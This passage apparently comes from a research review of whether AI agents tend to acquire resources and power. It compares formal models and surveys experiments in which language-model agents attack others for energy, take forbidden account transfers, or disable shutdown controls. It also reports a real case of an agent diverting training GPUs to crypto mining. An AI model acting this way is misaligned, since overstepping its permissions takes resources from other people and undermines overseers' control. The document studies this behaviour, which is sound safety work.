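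The argument about larger sets also assumes an ideal agent. Gallow observes that a longer menu takes longer to consider, and that other people may resent someone who has more options than they do. A shopper may reasonably prefer a short list that somebody else has chosen. Tarsney's agent finds its best strategy without effort, so it never has a reason to avoid a larger set to save time. The model can represent resentment, because other people's bad reactions would change the agent's lotteries, and the set might then not be larger.

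Gaining power in this sense also doesn't have to take power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza. Everyone in the group would go along with any suggestion, so each of them can bring about any order with certainty. He expects power to be at least partly a matter of rivalry when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open when gaining power means disempowering others.

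### Options that power cannot rank

To predict behaviour generally from power, an observer would need to compare any two options. The permuted relations allow more comparisons by treating the power to bring about one outcome as equal to the power to bring about another, but they still leave many pairs unranked. Tarsney proves (Proposition 5) that no ranking of every pair can predict, for every distribution that meets his conditions, which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

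The proof uses two options that give different kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, they work like this:

- Under the first, the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/9.
- Under the second, the agent triples the chance of one outcome, which gets a probability of 3/12 while the other nine get 1/12 each.

Suppose the agent is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest. The first option lets it rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 under the second option. Now suppose the agent is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest. Its expected utility is then 1/9 under the first option and 1/4 under the second. A distribution over goals can make nearly all agents easy to please, or nearly all hard to please, without favouring any particular outcome.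 The observer therefore needs to know something about what kind of goals the agent is likely to have before calling either option more powerful in a way that predicts behaviour.

This is a serious limit, because the first option resembles insurance and the second resembles investment, and real agents often choose between the two. But it matters less when one option offers almost unlimited power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty could both avoid what it dislikes and get what it likes most. Tarsney expects most expected-utility maximisers to be tempted by such power unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. He thinks convergence would be much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky and rules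 out a quiet life.

### The same offer of money in both models

Suppose somebody offers Sia extra money, which it can accept without conditions or effort. The two models give different predictions, which depend on what the money would let Sia do next. The first column of figures uses Tarsney's assumption that only outcomes matter, and the second uses Gallow's assumption that Sia may care about everything it does. Both columns assume that no two outcomes tie, and the second also assumes draws from a normal distribution.

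| What the money does | Accepts if only outcomes matter | Accepts if its own acts may matter too |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that Sia can use | 50% | 50% |
| Adds three projects to the two that Sia can already carry out | 80% | 71% |
| Raises the chance of Sia's favourite building from 50% to 80% | 100% | 58% |
| Adds three projects but makes the old two impossible | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, a Sia that cares only about outcomes has a favourite among five projects. There is a 60% chance that this project needs the money, and if it doesn't, the Sia tosses a coin, so the chance that it accepts the money is 60% + 20% = 80%. On the other assumption, carrying out one of the two old projects with the money in the bank is a different world from carrying it out without the money. That makes seven worlds, five of which follow from accepting, so the chance of accepting is 5/7, or about 71%.

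The gap is widest in the third row. The money helps with every building, so an agent that cares only about the building always accepts. On Gallow's assumption, Sia might prefer campaigning for a library and getting it without the money to getting the same library with it. Accepting then has only a slight advantage, because the money leaves less to chance. The models agree in the last row, where accepting and declining lead to completely different projects.

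Tarsney recognises that an agent might dislike seeking power as such, which is the possibility that separates the table's two columns. If an agent could dislike any act to any degree, no choice would be certain, so the 100% in the table would fall. But he expects the weaker forms of convergence to hold as long as the observer knows nothing about the agent's attitudes, and the 58% is consistent with this. His reason is that, without such knowledge, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it.

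The first column is probably the better guide for a goal such as proving a theorem, because whether the machine accepted money along the way makes no difference to the proof. In the second column, a machine may have scruples about taking gifts, but it is just as likely to have an equally strong desire to take them. Designers who gave a machine scruples would presumably do so deliberately rather than at random.

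Both columns also depend on the offer having no drawbacks. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If Sia had to queue at a bank for the money, the milk would arrive later, so it would decline. In Tarsney's model, declining would then allow an early delivery that accepting would not, and neither option would include everything the other makes possible.

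## Which assumptions produce the result

Omohundro, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Gans each describe an agent that takes resources from others. Gallow and Tarsney find weaker tendencies. Turner and colleagues prove results about shutdown and only conjecture one about resources. These authors differ on several assumptions at once, so comparing their conclusions doesn't show which assumption causes the results to differ.

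| Model | Who sets the goal | Can the agent get all it wants? | Cost of taking | Limits on action | Other agents | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's argument | A designer, who may choose almost any goal | Rarely | Below the gain, by assumption | One stock of resources for several uses | Owners who may fight or trade | Close to perfect, after self-repair |
| Regional model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The modeller, one goal at a time | Sometimes | Any, if the region returns more than went in | Depend on the resources allotted | Part of a region, and fully predictable | Perfect |
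| Bit Universe | The modeller, with a weight for each region | Yes, once every bit is a 1 | None | One burn and one flip per region at each step | None | Perfect |
| Gans's jungle economy | The modeller, who chooses paperclips | No, in the main result | None at first, later the cost of becoming stronger | Strength | Humans who can't join forces | Perfect |
| Turner and colleagues' Markov model | Nobody: every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | Not modelled | None | Routes between states | None | Perfect |
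| Turner and Tadepalli | Nobody: every rearrangement of the settings counts equally | Not modelled | None | Routes between outcomes | None | Any procedure that new settings can redirect |
| Gallow | Chance, over whole courses of events | Not modelled | Part of each option | The options on offer | Part of each option's chances | Perfect |
| Tarsney | Chance, over final outcomes | Sometimes | Part of each option | The options on offer | Part of each option's chances | Perfect |

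Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who sets the goal, as that column of the table shows. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, like Gans, specify an agent that can use more resources and cares little or nothing about where they come from. A random goal guarantees neither trait. Tarsney's result is certain only under the added assumptions that the resource helps with every outcome and that the agent doesn't care how it reaches an outcome.

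The column on rationality is nearly uniform, so perfect rationality needs a separate test, which comes last here.

### What energy from *h* is worth

The Bit Universe is small enough that its assumptions can be changed one at a time. In the original example, *h* is 0110 and has no weight, *a* is 0011 and *b* is 0101. The agent reaches a utility of 8 with *h* and 6 without it. The altered versions below and their sums are illustrations that do not come from Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

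Two units of energy from *h* add one point of utility. Without *h*, the agent burns two of the four 0s in *a* and *b* for the energy to flip the other two to 1s. With two units from *h*, it burns only one 0. One unit replaces the energy it would have got from the second 0, and the other unit flips that 0 to a 1. With four units, the agent burns none of the 0s and flips all four. A single leftover unit adds nothing.

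### Energy lost on the way

Suppose half the energy from *h* leaks away before it reaches *a* and *b*, so the four bits in *h* deliver two units. The agent burns one 0 in *a* or *b* for a third unit and flips the other three 0s, for a utility of 7. The leak halves the agent's gain from *h*, but the agent still has to burn all four bits, because two or three would deliver less than the two units it needs.

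If three quarters of the energy leaked away, *h* would deliver only one unit, which the agent couldn't use, but only because the example is so small. In a region of 400 bits, the same leak would leave 100 units, enough for 50 more 1s if at least 100 bits elsewhere were 0. In a large region, the agent stops taking bits only when taking one uses at least as much energy as it delivers.

A fixed energy requirement works differently. Suppose the agent must use a set amount of energy to enter *h* but loses nothing on the way back. If entry takes one unit, the agent burns a 0 in *a*, takes the energy from *h* and flips the remaining three 0s, for a utility of 7. If entry takes two units, it has to burn two 0s first, which leaves only two to flip, so its utility is 6, the same as if it had stayed away.

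The agent would get 7 if it could pay the two-unit toll afterwards. It lacks the resources to pay up front, just as Gans's AI lacked the resources for its first increase in strength. A toll also protects a small region better than a large one, because the agent pays it only once.

### Limits on storage and time

If the agent can store only one unit of energy, it still burns all of *h* and reaches 8, because it can spend the energy from each bit on a flip before burning the next.

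A storage limit would matter if the agent had to gather all its energy before using any. With room for two units, it could flip only two 0s, and *a* and *b* alone can supply that much energy.

A deadline can also make *h* unnecessary. Suppose the agent can make one burn or one flip per step, so each new 1 takes two steps. In four steps it can add two 1s and reach 6 without *h*. In six steps it can add three 1s and reach 7, but only with at least two bits from *h*. In eight steps it can reach 8 by burning all four bits.

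The four-step deadline removes the agent's reason to burn *h*, but the agent may still do so. Burning two bits there also gives it 6, so it has no preference between the two sources.

A time limit is also less likely to keep an agent from acquiring resources if they can make it faster, because being short of time could then give it an extra reason to take them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest modeling computing power with an agent that can act effectively only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources. They consider this somewhat ad hoc, because the agent in their model is outside the world it acts on and its speed isn't naturally part of any region.

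### Having enough

The agent in the original example can get everything it wants, but only by using all of *h*. If its utility stopped rising at 6, it could meet its goal from *a* and *b* alone, and taking from *h* would be optional. If utility stopped rising at 7, it would need at least two bits from *h*. Limits on wants, time and storage therefore lead to the same three results:

| Utility | If its wants stop at | If it has one action per step and a deadline of | If it must gather first and can store | Bits it must take from *h* |
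|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 steps | 2 units | None |
| 7 | 7 | 6 steps | 3 units | At least 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 steps | 4 units | All 4 |

A limit on an agent's wants also affects how large a penalty is needed to keep it out of *h*. Suppose the agent loses some utility for each bit it burns there. If its wants stop at 6, any loss is enough, since it has nothing to gain in *h*. If they stop at 7 or 8, the loss must exceed 0.5 per bit, because the agent gains one point for every two bits it burns. A designer who can keep an agent's wants within what it already has therefore needs only a small penalty to protect everyone else.

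This protection depends on the agent being sure of success. Suppose each flip fails 10% of the time and wastes the energy spent on it. An agent whose wants stop at 6 then has a use for *h* as a reserve. It can try its own bits first, but there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two flips fails, and then it needs energy from *h* to try again. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has a similar reason to take more than its goal seems to require.

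### The risk of losing everything

The people in *h* do nothing in the original example. Let *p* be the probability that they resist successfully and leave the agent with a utility of 0. Taking all of *h* is then worth 8(1 − *p*), and staying away is worth 6, so taking pays only if

8(1 − *p*) > 6,

that is, if *p* is below 1/4.

The threshold depends on what the agent already has. If it could get only 2 without *h*, it would accept any risk below 3/4. An agent that wants no more than 7 would accept only a risk below 1/7, because it has less to gain.

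Risk aversion, which Thorstad lists among the ways to block bad trade-offs, has a similar effect. An agent that compares the square roots of these numbers avoids *h* unless the risk is below about 13%. Making cooperation more attractive, as Shulman advises, instead raises what the agent gets without fighting.

So far the agent faces one risk, however much it takes. If each bit carries its own risk *q*, the agent may take only part of *h*:

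| Risk for each bit taken | Take nothing | Take two bits | Take all four bits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 6.32 | 6.52 | All four |
| 7% | 6 | 6.05 | 5.98 | Two |
| 8% | 6 | 5.92 | 5.73 | None |

The first two bits raise utility from 6 to 7, a gain of about 17%. The next two raise it from 7 to 8, a gain of about 14%, and put more at stake. Resistance that grows with the amount taken can therefore produce moderation, but in this example it does so only within a narrow range of risks.

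### Agents that miss the best plan

All these agents still find the best plan without effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this assumption more or less amounts to omniscience, including knowledge of the laws of physics. The economist Herbert Simon objected to theories of human choice on similar grounds, arguing that the classic rules of choice demand calculating skills that no human has, as Byron recounts in *Satisficing and Maximizing*.

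Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that part of their result holds without perfect maximisation. They are confident that if a perfect maximiser would find a way to strip a region of resources, a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates one would very likely strip it too, provided it could work out how, which is a demanding condition.

The result in the Bit Universe depends on planning. An agent that looks only one action ahead never burns anything, because a burn by itself doesn't add a 1. It therefore stays at 4 and leaves *h* intact.

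An agent that looks two actions ahead can plan to burn a bit and then flip a 0. But it has no preference between burning a bit in *h* and burning a spare 0 in *a*, since either leads to one more 1. Suppose it picks at random among the bits it could burn to gain a point with its next action, and repeats this until no gains remain. It burns all of *h* one time in eight and leaves *h* alone one time in six. In the other 71% of cases, it burns two bits.

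This agent spares part of *h* by mistake. It wastes some of its own 0s as fuel and then has nothing left to flip, so it has no use for the rest of *h*. On average it takes about 1.9 bits of *h*, while the agent that looks one action ahead takes none and the perfect planner takes four. Better planning leads the agent to take more of *h*, even though its goal stays the same.

An imperfect agent may also take resources for reasons that don't apply to a perfect one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention computing power, information about truths that are hard to compute, and improvements to the agent's own rationality. The perfect planner in the Bit Universe would gain nothing from these. Dropping the assumption of perfect rationality could therefore raise or lower the amount an agent takes.

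Thorstad objects that the models make a powerful agent's mind too simple. He points out that psychologists use reinforcement learning to describe large parts of animal cognition, but generally think it gives a badly incomplete account of human cognition. In the Bit Universe, however, a more complex mind would change what happens to *h* only if it changed the agent's goal or the rules the agent accepts.

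### Choosing less than the best

Turner and Tadepalli prove that their counting result holds for several ways of choosing that do not always pick the best option. One is the Boltzmann rule, under which an agent is more likely to pick an option the higher its expected utility, but may pick any of them. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and at one setting of the rule's randomness, the agent picks the best option 99.3% of the time. Another way is to draw a few options at random and take the best of those.

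The result also holds for any other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli expect, but don't prove, that a planning method that approaches the best plan as it runs will show the tendency after some finite time.

These results count against the idea that noise alone makes an agent safe, but they don't establish that a noisy agent would burn *h*, because they are about sets of outcomes. An agent can fall outside these results only if it considers something besides expected utility, such as a rule against entering *h*.

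Simon's satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough, can choose very differently from an agent whose wants are limited. Suppose one agent accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least nine paperclips, and another maximises expected utility, which rises with the number of paperclips only up to nine. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten. The satisficer may accept it, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The second agent would much rather make nine for certain.

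A satisficer also needs a rule for choosing among plans that meet its threshold. In the Bit Universe, a satisficer that requires a utility of at least 6 can reach 909 acceptable final arrangements by burning bits anywhere and turning 0s into 1s in *a* and *b*. Only six of these leave *h* untouched. If the satisficer picks one of the 909 at random, it takes something from *h* more than 99% of the time and burns all of *h* about 8% of the time.

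Most of these arrangements are wasteful, since the agent burns bits it doesn't need. As with Dreamland, the figure depends on what you count. A satisficer that chose at random between "leave *h* alone", "take two bits" and "take everything" would leave *h* alone a third of the time. One that started from the smallest changes and stopped at the first acceptable plan could leave *h* alone every time. In that case, the modest threshold makes leaving *h* alone acceptable, but the agent chooses that plan because of its search method.

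A satisficer may choose to become a maximiser. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a maximiser always achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same utility function. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that is good enough, turning itself into a maximiser is also good enough, and may be easier if it can rewrite itself.

Several readers correctly objected that a satisficer has no reason to change once it meets its threshold. Armstrong's argument therefore has the same gap as Theorem 1 of the regional model, which shows that the agent is allowed to take resources but not that it will.

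One reader supplied a case where the satisficer does have a reason to become a maximiser. A contestant on a game show wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5, which isn't enough. If she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss, she will turn down the nine and get ten, which raises her expected prize to exactly nine.

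A satisficer that could commit to a whole plan wouldn't need to rewrite itself, because it could decide in advance to turn down the nine. But it would then act just as the maximiser does. The example works because the threshold is as high as the value of the best available plan. With a threshold of 8.5, the contestant wouldn't need to rewrite herself.

### Limited optimisation

Other designs are meant to limit how hard an agent optimises. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It ranks plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the best 10%. To illustrate the problem she wanted to address, MIRI described a maximiser that is given the task of making money on the stock market and would do so even if it caused a crash.

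How much this helps depends on the plans in the list. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ordinary plans for improving *a* and *b*. Of these, 990 leave *h* alone and reach 6 at most, while the other ten burn *h* and reach 8. A maximiser always picks one of the ten. An agent that picks at random from the best 10% chooses among 100 plans, ten of which burn *h*, so it burns *h* 10% of the time. If it picks from the best 1%, it burns *h* every time.

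The quantilizer is therefore safest when harmful plans are rare in the list and the fraction it picks from is large, but a larger fraction also includes more mediocre plans. If most of the plans harmed *h*, as in the list of 909 arrangements, picking at random would offer little protection. Even a 10% chance of losing *h* would be a serious risk, because people live there.

Another approach, described in *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs*, is to give the agent a target. In the simplest case, its goal is to make the expected value of some variable equal to a given number. In the Bit Universe, an agent with a target of 6 could leave *h* alone and get exactly 6. A plan certain to burn all of *h* and reach 8 would be acceptable to the satisficer but not to this agent, because it overshoots the target.

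But some plans that burn *h* still meet the target. If taking all of *h* has a one-in-four chance of ending in 0, its expected utility is 0.75 × 8 = 6, which is exactly the target. The agent could also meet the target by burning *h* and wasting the extra energy. Designers would have to give the agent another reason to leave *h* alone, such as a penalty for changing more than necessary.

### Which assumptions are essential

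An agent has a reason to take energy from *h* only if more energy would still get it something it wants, taking that energy yields more than it uses up, and the gain outweighs the risk and any value the agent places on *h*. Even without such a reason, an agent that places no value on *h* may take from it out of indifference.

Most of the other changes affect only the amount taken, until they become large enough to break one of these conditions. Losing half the energy on the way doesn't break any of them, but a four-step deadline breaks one because the agent then has no use for energy from *h*. Short-sightedness usually reduces what the agent takes, and only an agent that can't see past its next action takes nothing.

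The result does not require perfect rationality either. This assumption simplifies the proofs and makes the predictions exact, but an agent needs only enough foresight to see that it can use the energy in *h* to get the 1s it wants elsewhere. Limited optimisation can make the agent less likely to use that energy, but does not by itself make the agent value *h* or bar the agent from using it.

The agent's indifference to *h* matters more than any other setting in the example. If the weight it places on *h* were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the thresholds of 0.5 and 1 mean that it would burn all of *h* in 25% of cases, burn only the two 0s in *h* in another 25%, and take nothing in the remaining half. With a range from 0 to 10, it would take nothing in 90% of cases.

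The Bit Universe does not determine which range is realistic. Thorstad expects mistaken goals to vary less as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, much as they do in people. If he is right, very low weights should become rarer in the systems most able to act on them. But the weight an agent must place on *h* for *h* to be safe also rises with the agent's ability.

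## What tests of AI systems show about resource acquisition

The modeller of the Bit Universe wrote down how much the agent cares about *h*. A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text and, with the right tools, to operate a computer. Its goals, if it has any, can't be looked up in the same way, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, although many of their tests also cover other behaviour that instrumental goals might explain, such as resisting shutdown.

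### What would count as evidence

If the formal models apply to AI systems, tests should show agents with varied goals gathering resources that nobody told them to gather, and stopping when more resources would no longer help.

Suppose an agent is asked to translate a manual and rents a second computer that nobody mentioned. If it also rents one when asked to design a bridge, the cause probably isn't specific to translation. If it cancels the rental when it finishes, it probably wanted the computer only as a means, since an agent that valued computers for their own sake would keep it.

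An agent's failure to stop acquiring resources is less informative than its stopping. Under Theorem 1 of the regional model, an agent can take things it has no use for if it loses nothing by doing so, and an agent that is unsure of success may want a reserve. A good test therefore puts the agent at a disadvantage for holding surplus resources.

The agent may also have rented the computer for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. The prompt may have hinted at it, or the agent may be continuing a familiar kind of story about ambitious machines. If its developers trained it on scores, it may have learned to raise the score instead of doing the task well. An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

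| Possible cause | Change that should affect the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The resource helps with the task | Make the resource useless and leave the rest alone |
| The agent is following instructions | Reword what the prompt suggests or permits |
| The agent is imitating its training text | Change the story around the task but not the payoffs |
| The agent is exploiting a scoring rule | Change how the score is calculated but not the task |

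The causes can overlap. An agent that rents computers to get a higher score is still using them as a means, but its final goal is the score.

### What models write when asked

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks of six kinds: evading shutdown, breaking into computer systems, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. None of these is specifically about acquiring resources, though a model that ran copies of itself would need computing power.

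*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to test 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The first version had learned to imitate example answers, and the second had also learned from pairs of answers in which one was better. The other 14 came from a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, and rewards correct ones. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

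| Stage of training | Positives out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Turner and Tadepalli expected sufficiently advanced training to produce agents that seek power. In this test, the rate rose at first, but further reinforcement learning reduced it to less than half its starting level. In a preliminary comparison of the first and last stages, the rate for a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

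The decline is less steep in the underlying scores, whose average fell from 0.30 to 0.22. The peak is also uncertain. When Alparslan and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the same responses, its judgments matched GPT-4o's on only 55% of them at step 200, compared with 88% for the final version. They also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their responses may have been cut off before they reached a plan.

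Wording could be another cause, since 41 of the 76 prompts use openly harmful language. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful language and two other features of the framing explained about 15% of the variation in scores. The average fell by the same amount after the effect of harmful language was removed, as far as a simple statistical method could detect it.

The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily strengthens instrumental reasoning regardless of what it rewards. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that could use more resources. A model gains nothing from a second computer when its only task is to write down the answer to a mathematics problem, so it doesn't meet the central condition of Theorem 2, that the resources improve the outcome. The benchmark also records only what a model writes, and a model might describe a plan that it would never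 carry out.

### Killing for energy in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let models act, but only in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Each agent uses one unit of energy to stay still and two to move, gains 50 when it reaches an energy source, and dies when it runs out. It can also give energy to other agents or kill them and take theirs, much as the strong take from the weak in the jungle economy.

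In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with a standard prompt and again with one sentence added, "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacks with standard prompt | Attacks with "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
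| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials with the standard prompt and in all of them with the extra sentence.

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of genuine survival instincts and read GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as support for this, but imitation explains the restraint at least as well. The extra sentence changed nothing about the energy, so an agent that attacked because the energy was useful would have had the same reason in both versions, unless it concluded that dying in a game didn't matter. The standard prompt tells agents that they can die and that they can "attack and kill" others for energy,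 which resembles the opening of many survival stories. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results with milder wording, but they themselves trace the behaviour to the survival reasoning in human writing.

The agents in this test also had no task, so the energy served no stated final goal. A second experiment gave a single agent the goal of fetching treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the path was safe, but only 33% of the time when it crossed deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions.

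An agent that wants only treasure has reason to stay alive only because survival helps it get the treasure. If the only route leads through poison, it loses nothing by trying. So the models that held back were not protecting themselves for the sake of the task. They may have learned caution about death from their training text, or they may have treated survival as a goal in its own right. Either way, their behaviour doesn't fit Omohundro's account of why agents protect themselves.

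### Making the shortcut useless

The simulation never varied how useful the energy was while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) makes this comparison in seven office tasks that an agent carries out at a computer terminal. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud computing credits. The agent can scale down the team's services or ask for an extension, but it also has a tool that takes credits from another team's account, a transfer that normally needs the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use someone else's higher-priority account. In a third, it could use a restricted reserve to make an audit balance. The other four are mainly about keeping a process going, for example by disabling the controls that would end it.

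The prompt never mentions the shortcut, which the agent finds among the files and tools. The test determines whether the agent took the shortcut by checking the state of the computer, not by relying on the agent's own account.

They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.6. Each model did every task three times under eight conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The following table converts the percentages for each condition into counts:

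| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with a vague policy instead of a ban | 14 |
| Same as baseline, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Same, with existential language added | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

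The two conditions in which agents had permission to take the shortcut are the most direct test of the usefulness assumption. Agents took the shortcut in 17 runs when it helped and in only 1 when it didn't, so following instructions can't fully explain their behavior. Permission still had an effect, because agents took the useful shortcut in only 4 runs when the policy banned it.

The largest increase came from blocking the official route. A simple calculation, which isn't from the paper, shows why an agent that maximises expected utility would react this way. Suppose the agent gains 1 unit of utility from finishing the task and loses *s* from breaking the policy. The official route worked about 96% of the time when open, so even a perfect shortcut would add only about 0.04, and any *s* above that would stop the agent from taking it. When the official route is blocked, the shortcut can add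 as much as 1, so *s* must be above 1 to guarantee that the agent won't take it.

The same calculation explains why describing success as critical made no difference. If the agent can finish the task honestly, the shortcut adds almost nothing, however important the task is. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that blocked routes matter more than high stakes, but they raised the stakes only while the honest route was open. Under the formal models, stakes would matter most when the honest route was blocked.

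Agents took the shortcut in only 18% of runs even when the official route was blocked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it under any condition. In one run of the credits task, GPT-5.5 reported that the team was still 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. An agent might behave this way because it has a strong enough scruple, or because reporting a problem counts as success by its own standards. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they observed the agents' behaviour and not their goals. In other runs, an agent may have failed to find the shortcut or to use it.

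Two models accounted for most of the positive cases. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models together took it in 2.2%. The results also varied by task. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, including the task with the cloud credits but not those with the priority account or the audit reserve. A general tendency to acquire resources should have appeared in all three tasks that offered resources. Because each of those tasks had its own resource and rules, the experiment can't establish whether one model would seek the same resource for many different goals.

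A review of the 86 cases, done largely by other AI models, classified 83 as real shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent tried the official route first, and in 69 it opened the relevant policy or a similar document before breaking it. Two of the three doubtful cases came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had apparently only read a file that the automatic check flagged as altered.

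Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then tried to reduce the behaviour in the two Gemini models, using the three tasks with the most cases and keeping the official route blocked. With no added measures, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three measures cut this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy, a statement of the specific rule in the prompt, and a tool for reporting the blockage that counted as completing the task. In terms of the formal models, the first two may raise the penalty for the shortcut, while the reporting tool raises what the agent can get without it. Shulman's advice to make cooperation more attractive works in the same way as the reporting tool.

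Other explanations remain. A model may have learned from its training text that people who run short of something borrow it from a colleague, and this habit would also disappear when borrowing had no use. Some models may have suspected a test without writing it down. The transcripts contain 11 clear cases of written suspicion, and the agent took the shortcut in only one.

### Knowing when to stop

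The credits task offers a little evidence about whether agents stop acquiring resources once they have enough. In the run where GPT-5.5 gave up, it was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 had the same shortfall in its own run and moved exactly 500 credits from the other team. An agent with a satiable goal would also take only what it needed if every extra credit made a complaint more likely. But the task specified the amount, so GLM-5.1 didn't have to decide for itself how much was enough.

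Masumori and Ikegami observed something similar over a longer period. GPT-4.1 mini agents settled in the energy-rich parts of the grid once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, even though moving uses more energy than staying still. They may have been exploring for its own sake rather than to hoard energy.

In the jungle economy, an agent that has all it can use takes nothing from anyone. But *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated society of language-model agents, found more aggression and territorial behaviour when food was plentiful than under the other conditions, though agents shared energy under all of them. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't explain why such agents fight.

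Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, directly tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, stop adding to a quantity when they have enough. They ran each test ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. In one test, the model must keep a quantity near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. The quantity falls by an average of one unit per step, and the model chooses how much to add. It earns one point for each unit it adds, but loses points if the quantity ends up more than 10 units from the target. At 11 units above the target, it loses 110 points per step, so adding more is clearly a mistake.

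In the four tests that Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe, some runs succeeded from start to finish, and in many others the model behaved sensibly for dozens of steps before it went wrong. The failing models sometimes pushed a quantity far past its useful level or pursued one objective and neglected another. But in a test with a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake, letting the stock grow to its maximum and then harvesting too little.

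Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the overshooting to a runaway optimiser, but an agent that maximised the available points would have stopped. They also suggest a simpler cause, that the model copies the earlier moves it sees in its record. Gathering was the assigned action, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would gather resources unprompted.

This result is relevant to the assumption that a satiable goal limits what an agent takes, as it did in the altered Bit Universe. The goal no longer limits the agent if it loses track of the limit after 50 steps, whatever the cause. Both AI models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may keep to a target for longer.

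### Computing power diverted during training

ROME's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), says that the agent, which was built to write software, diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to cryptocurrency mining. No prompt had asked for this, and its tasks didn't require it. This happened outside any experiment, while the developers were training ROME on Alibaba Cloud's servers. They received security alerts about unusual activity, including signs of mining, and first suspected an intruder or a badly configured system. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the activity coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

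The mining meets the first criterion better than any of the experiments, since none of the prompts requested it. But *Let It Flow* gives no figure for how often the mining happened and no evidence that ROME had any use for the proceeds. It also doesn't compare tasks where more computing power would help with tasks where it wouldn't. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect", which blurs the relevant distinction, because an instrumental action serves a purpose and a side effect need not.

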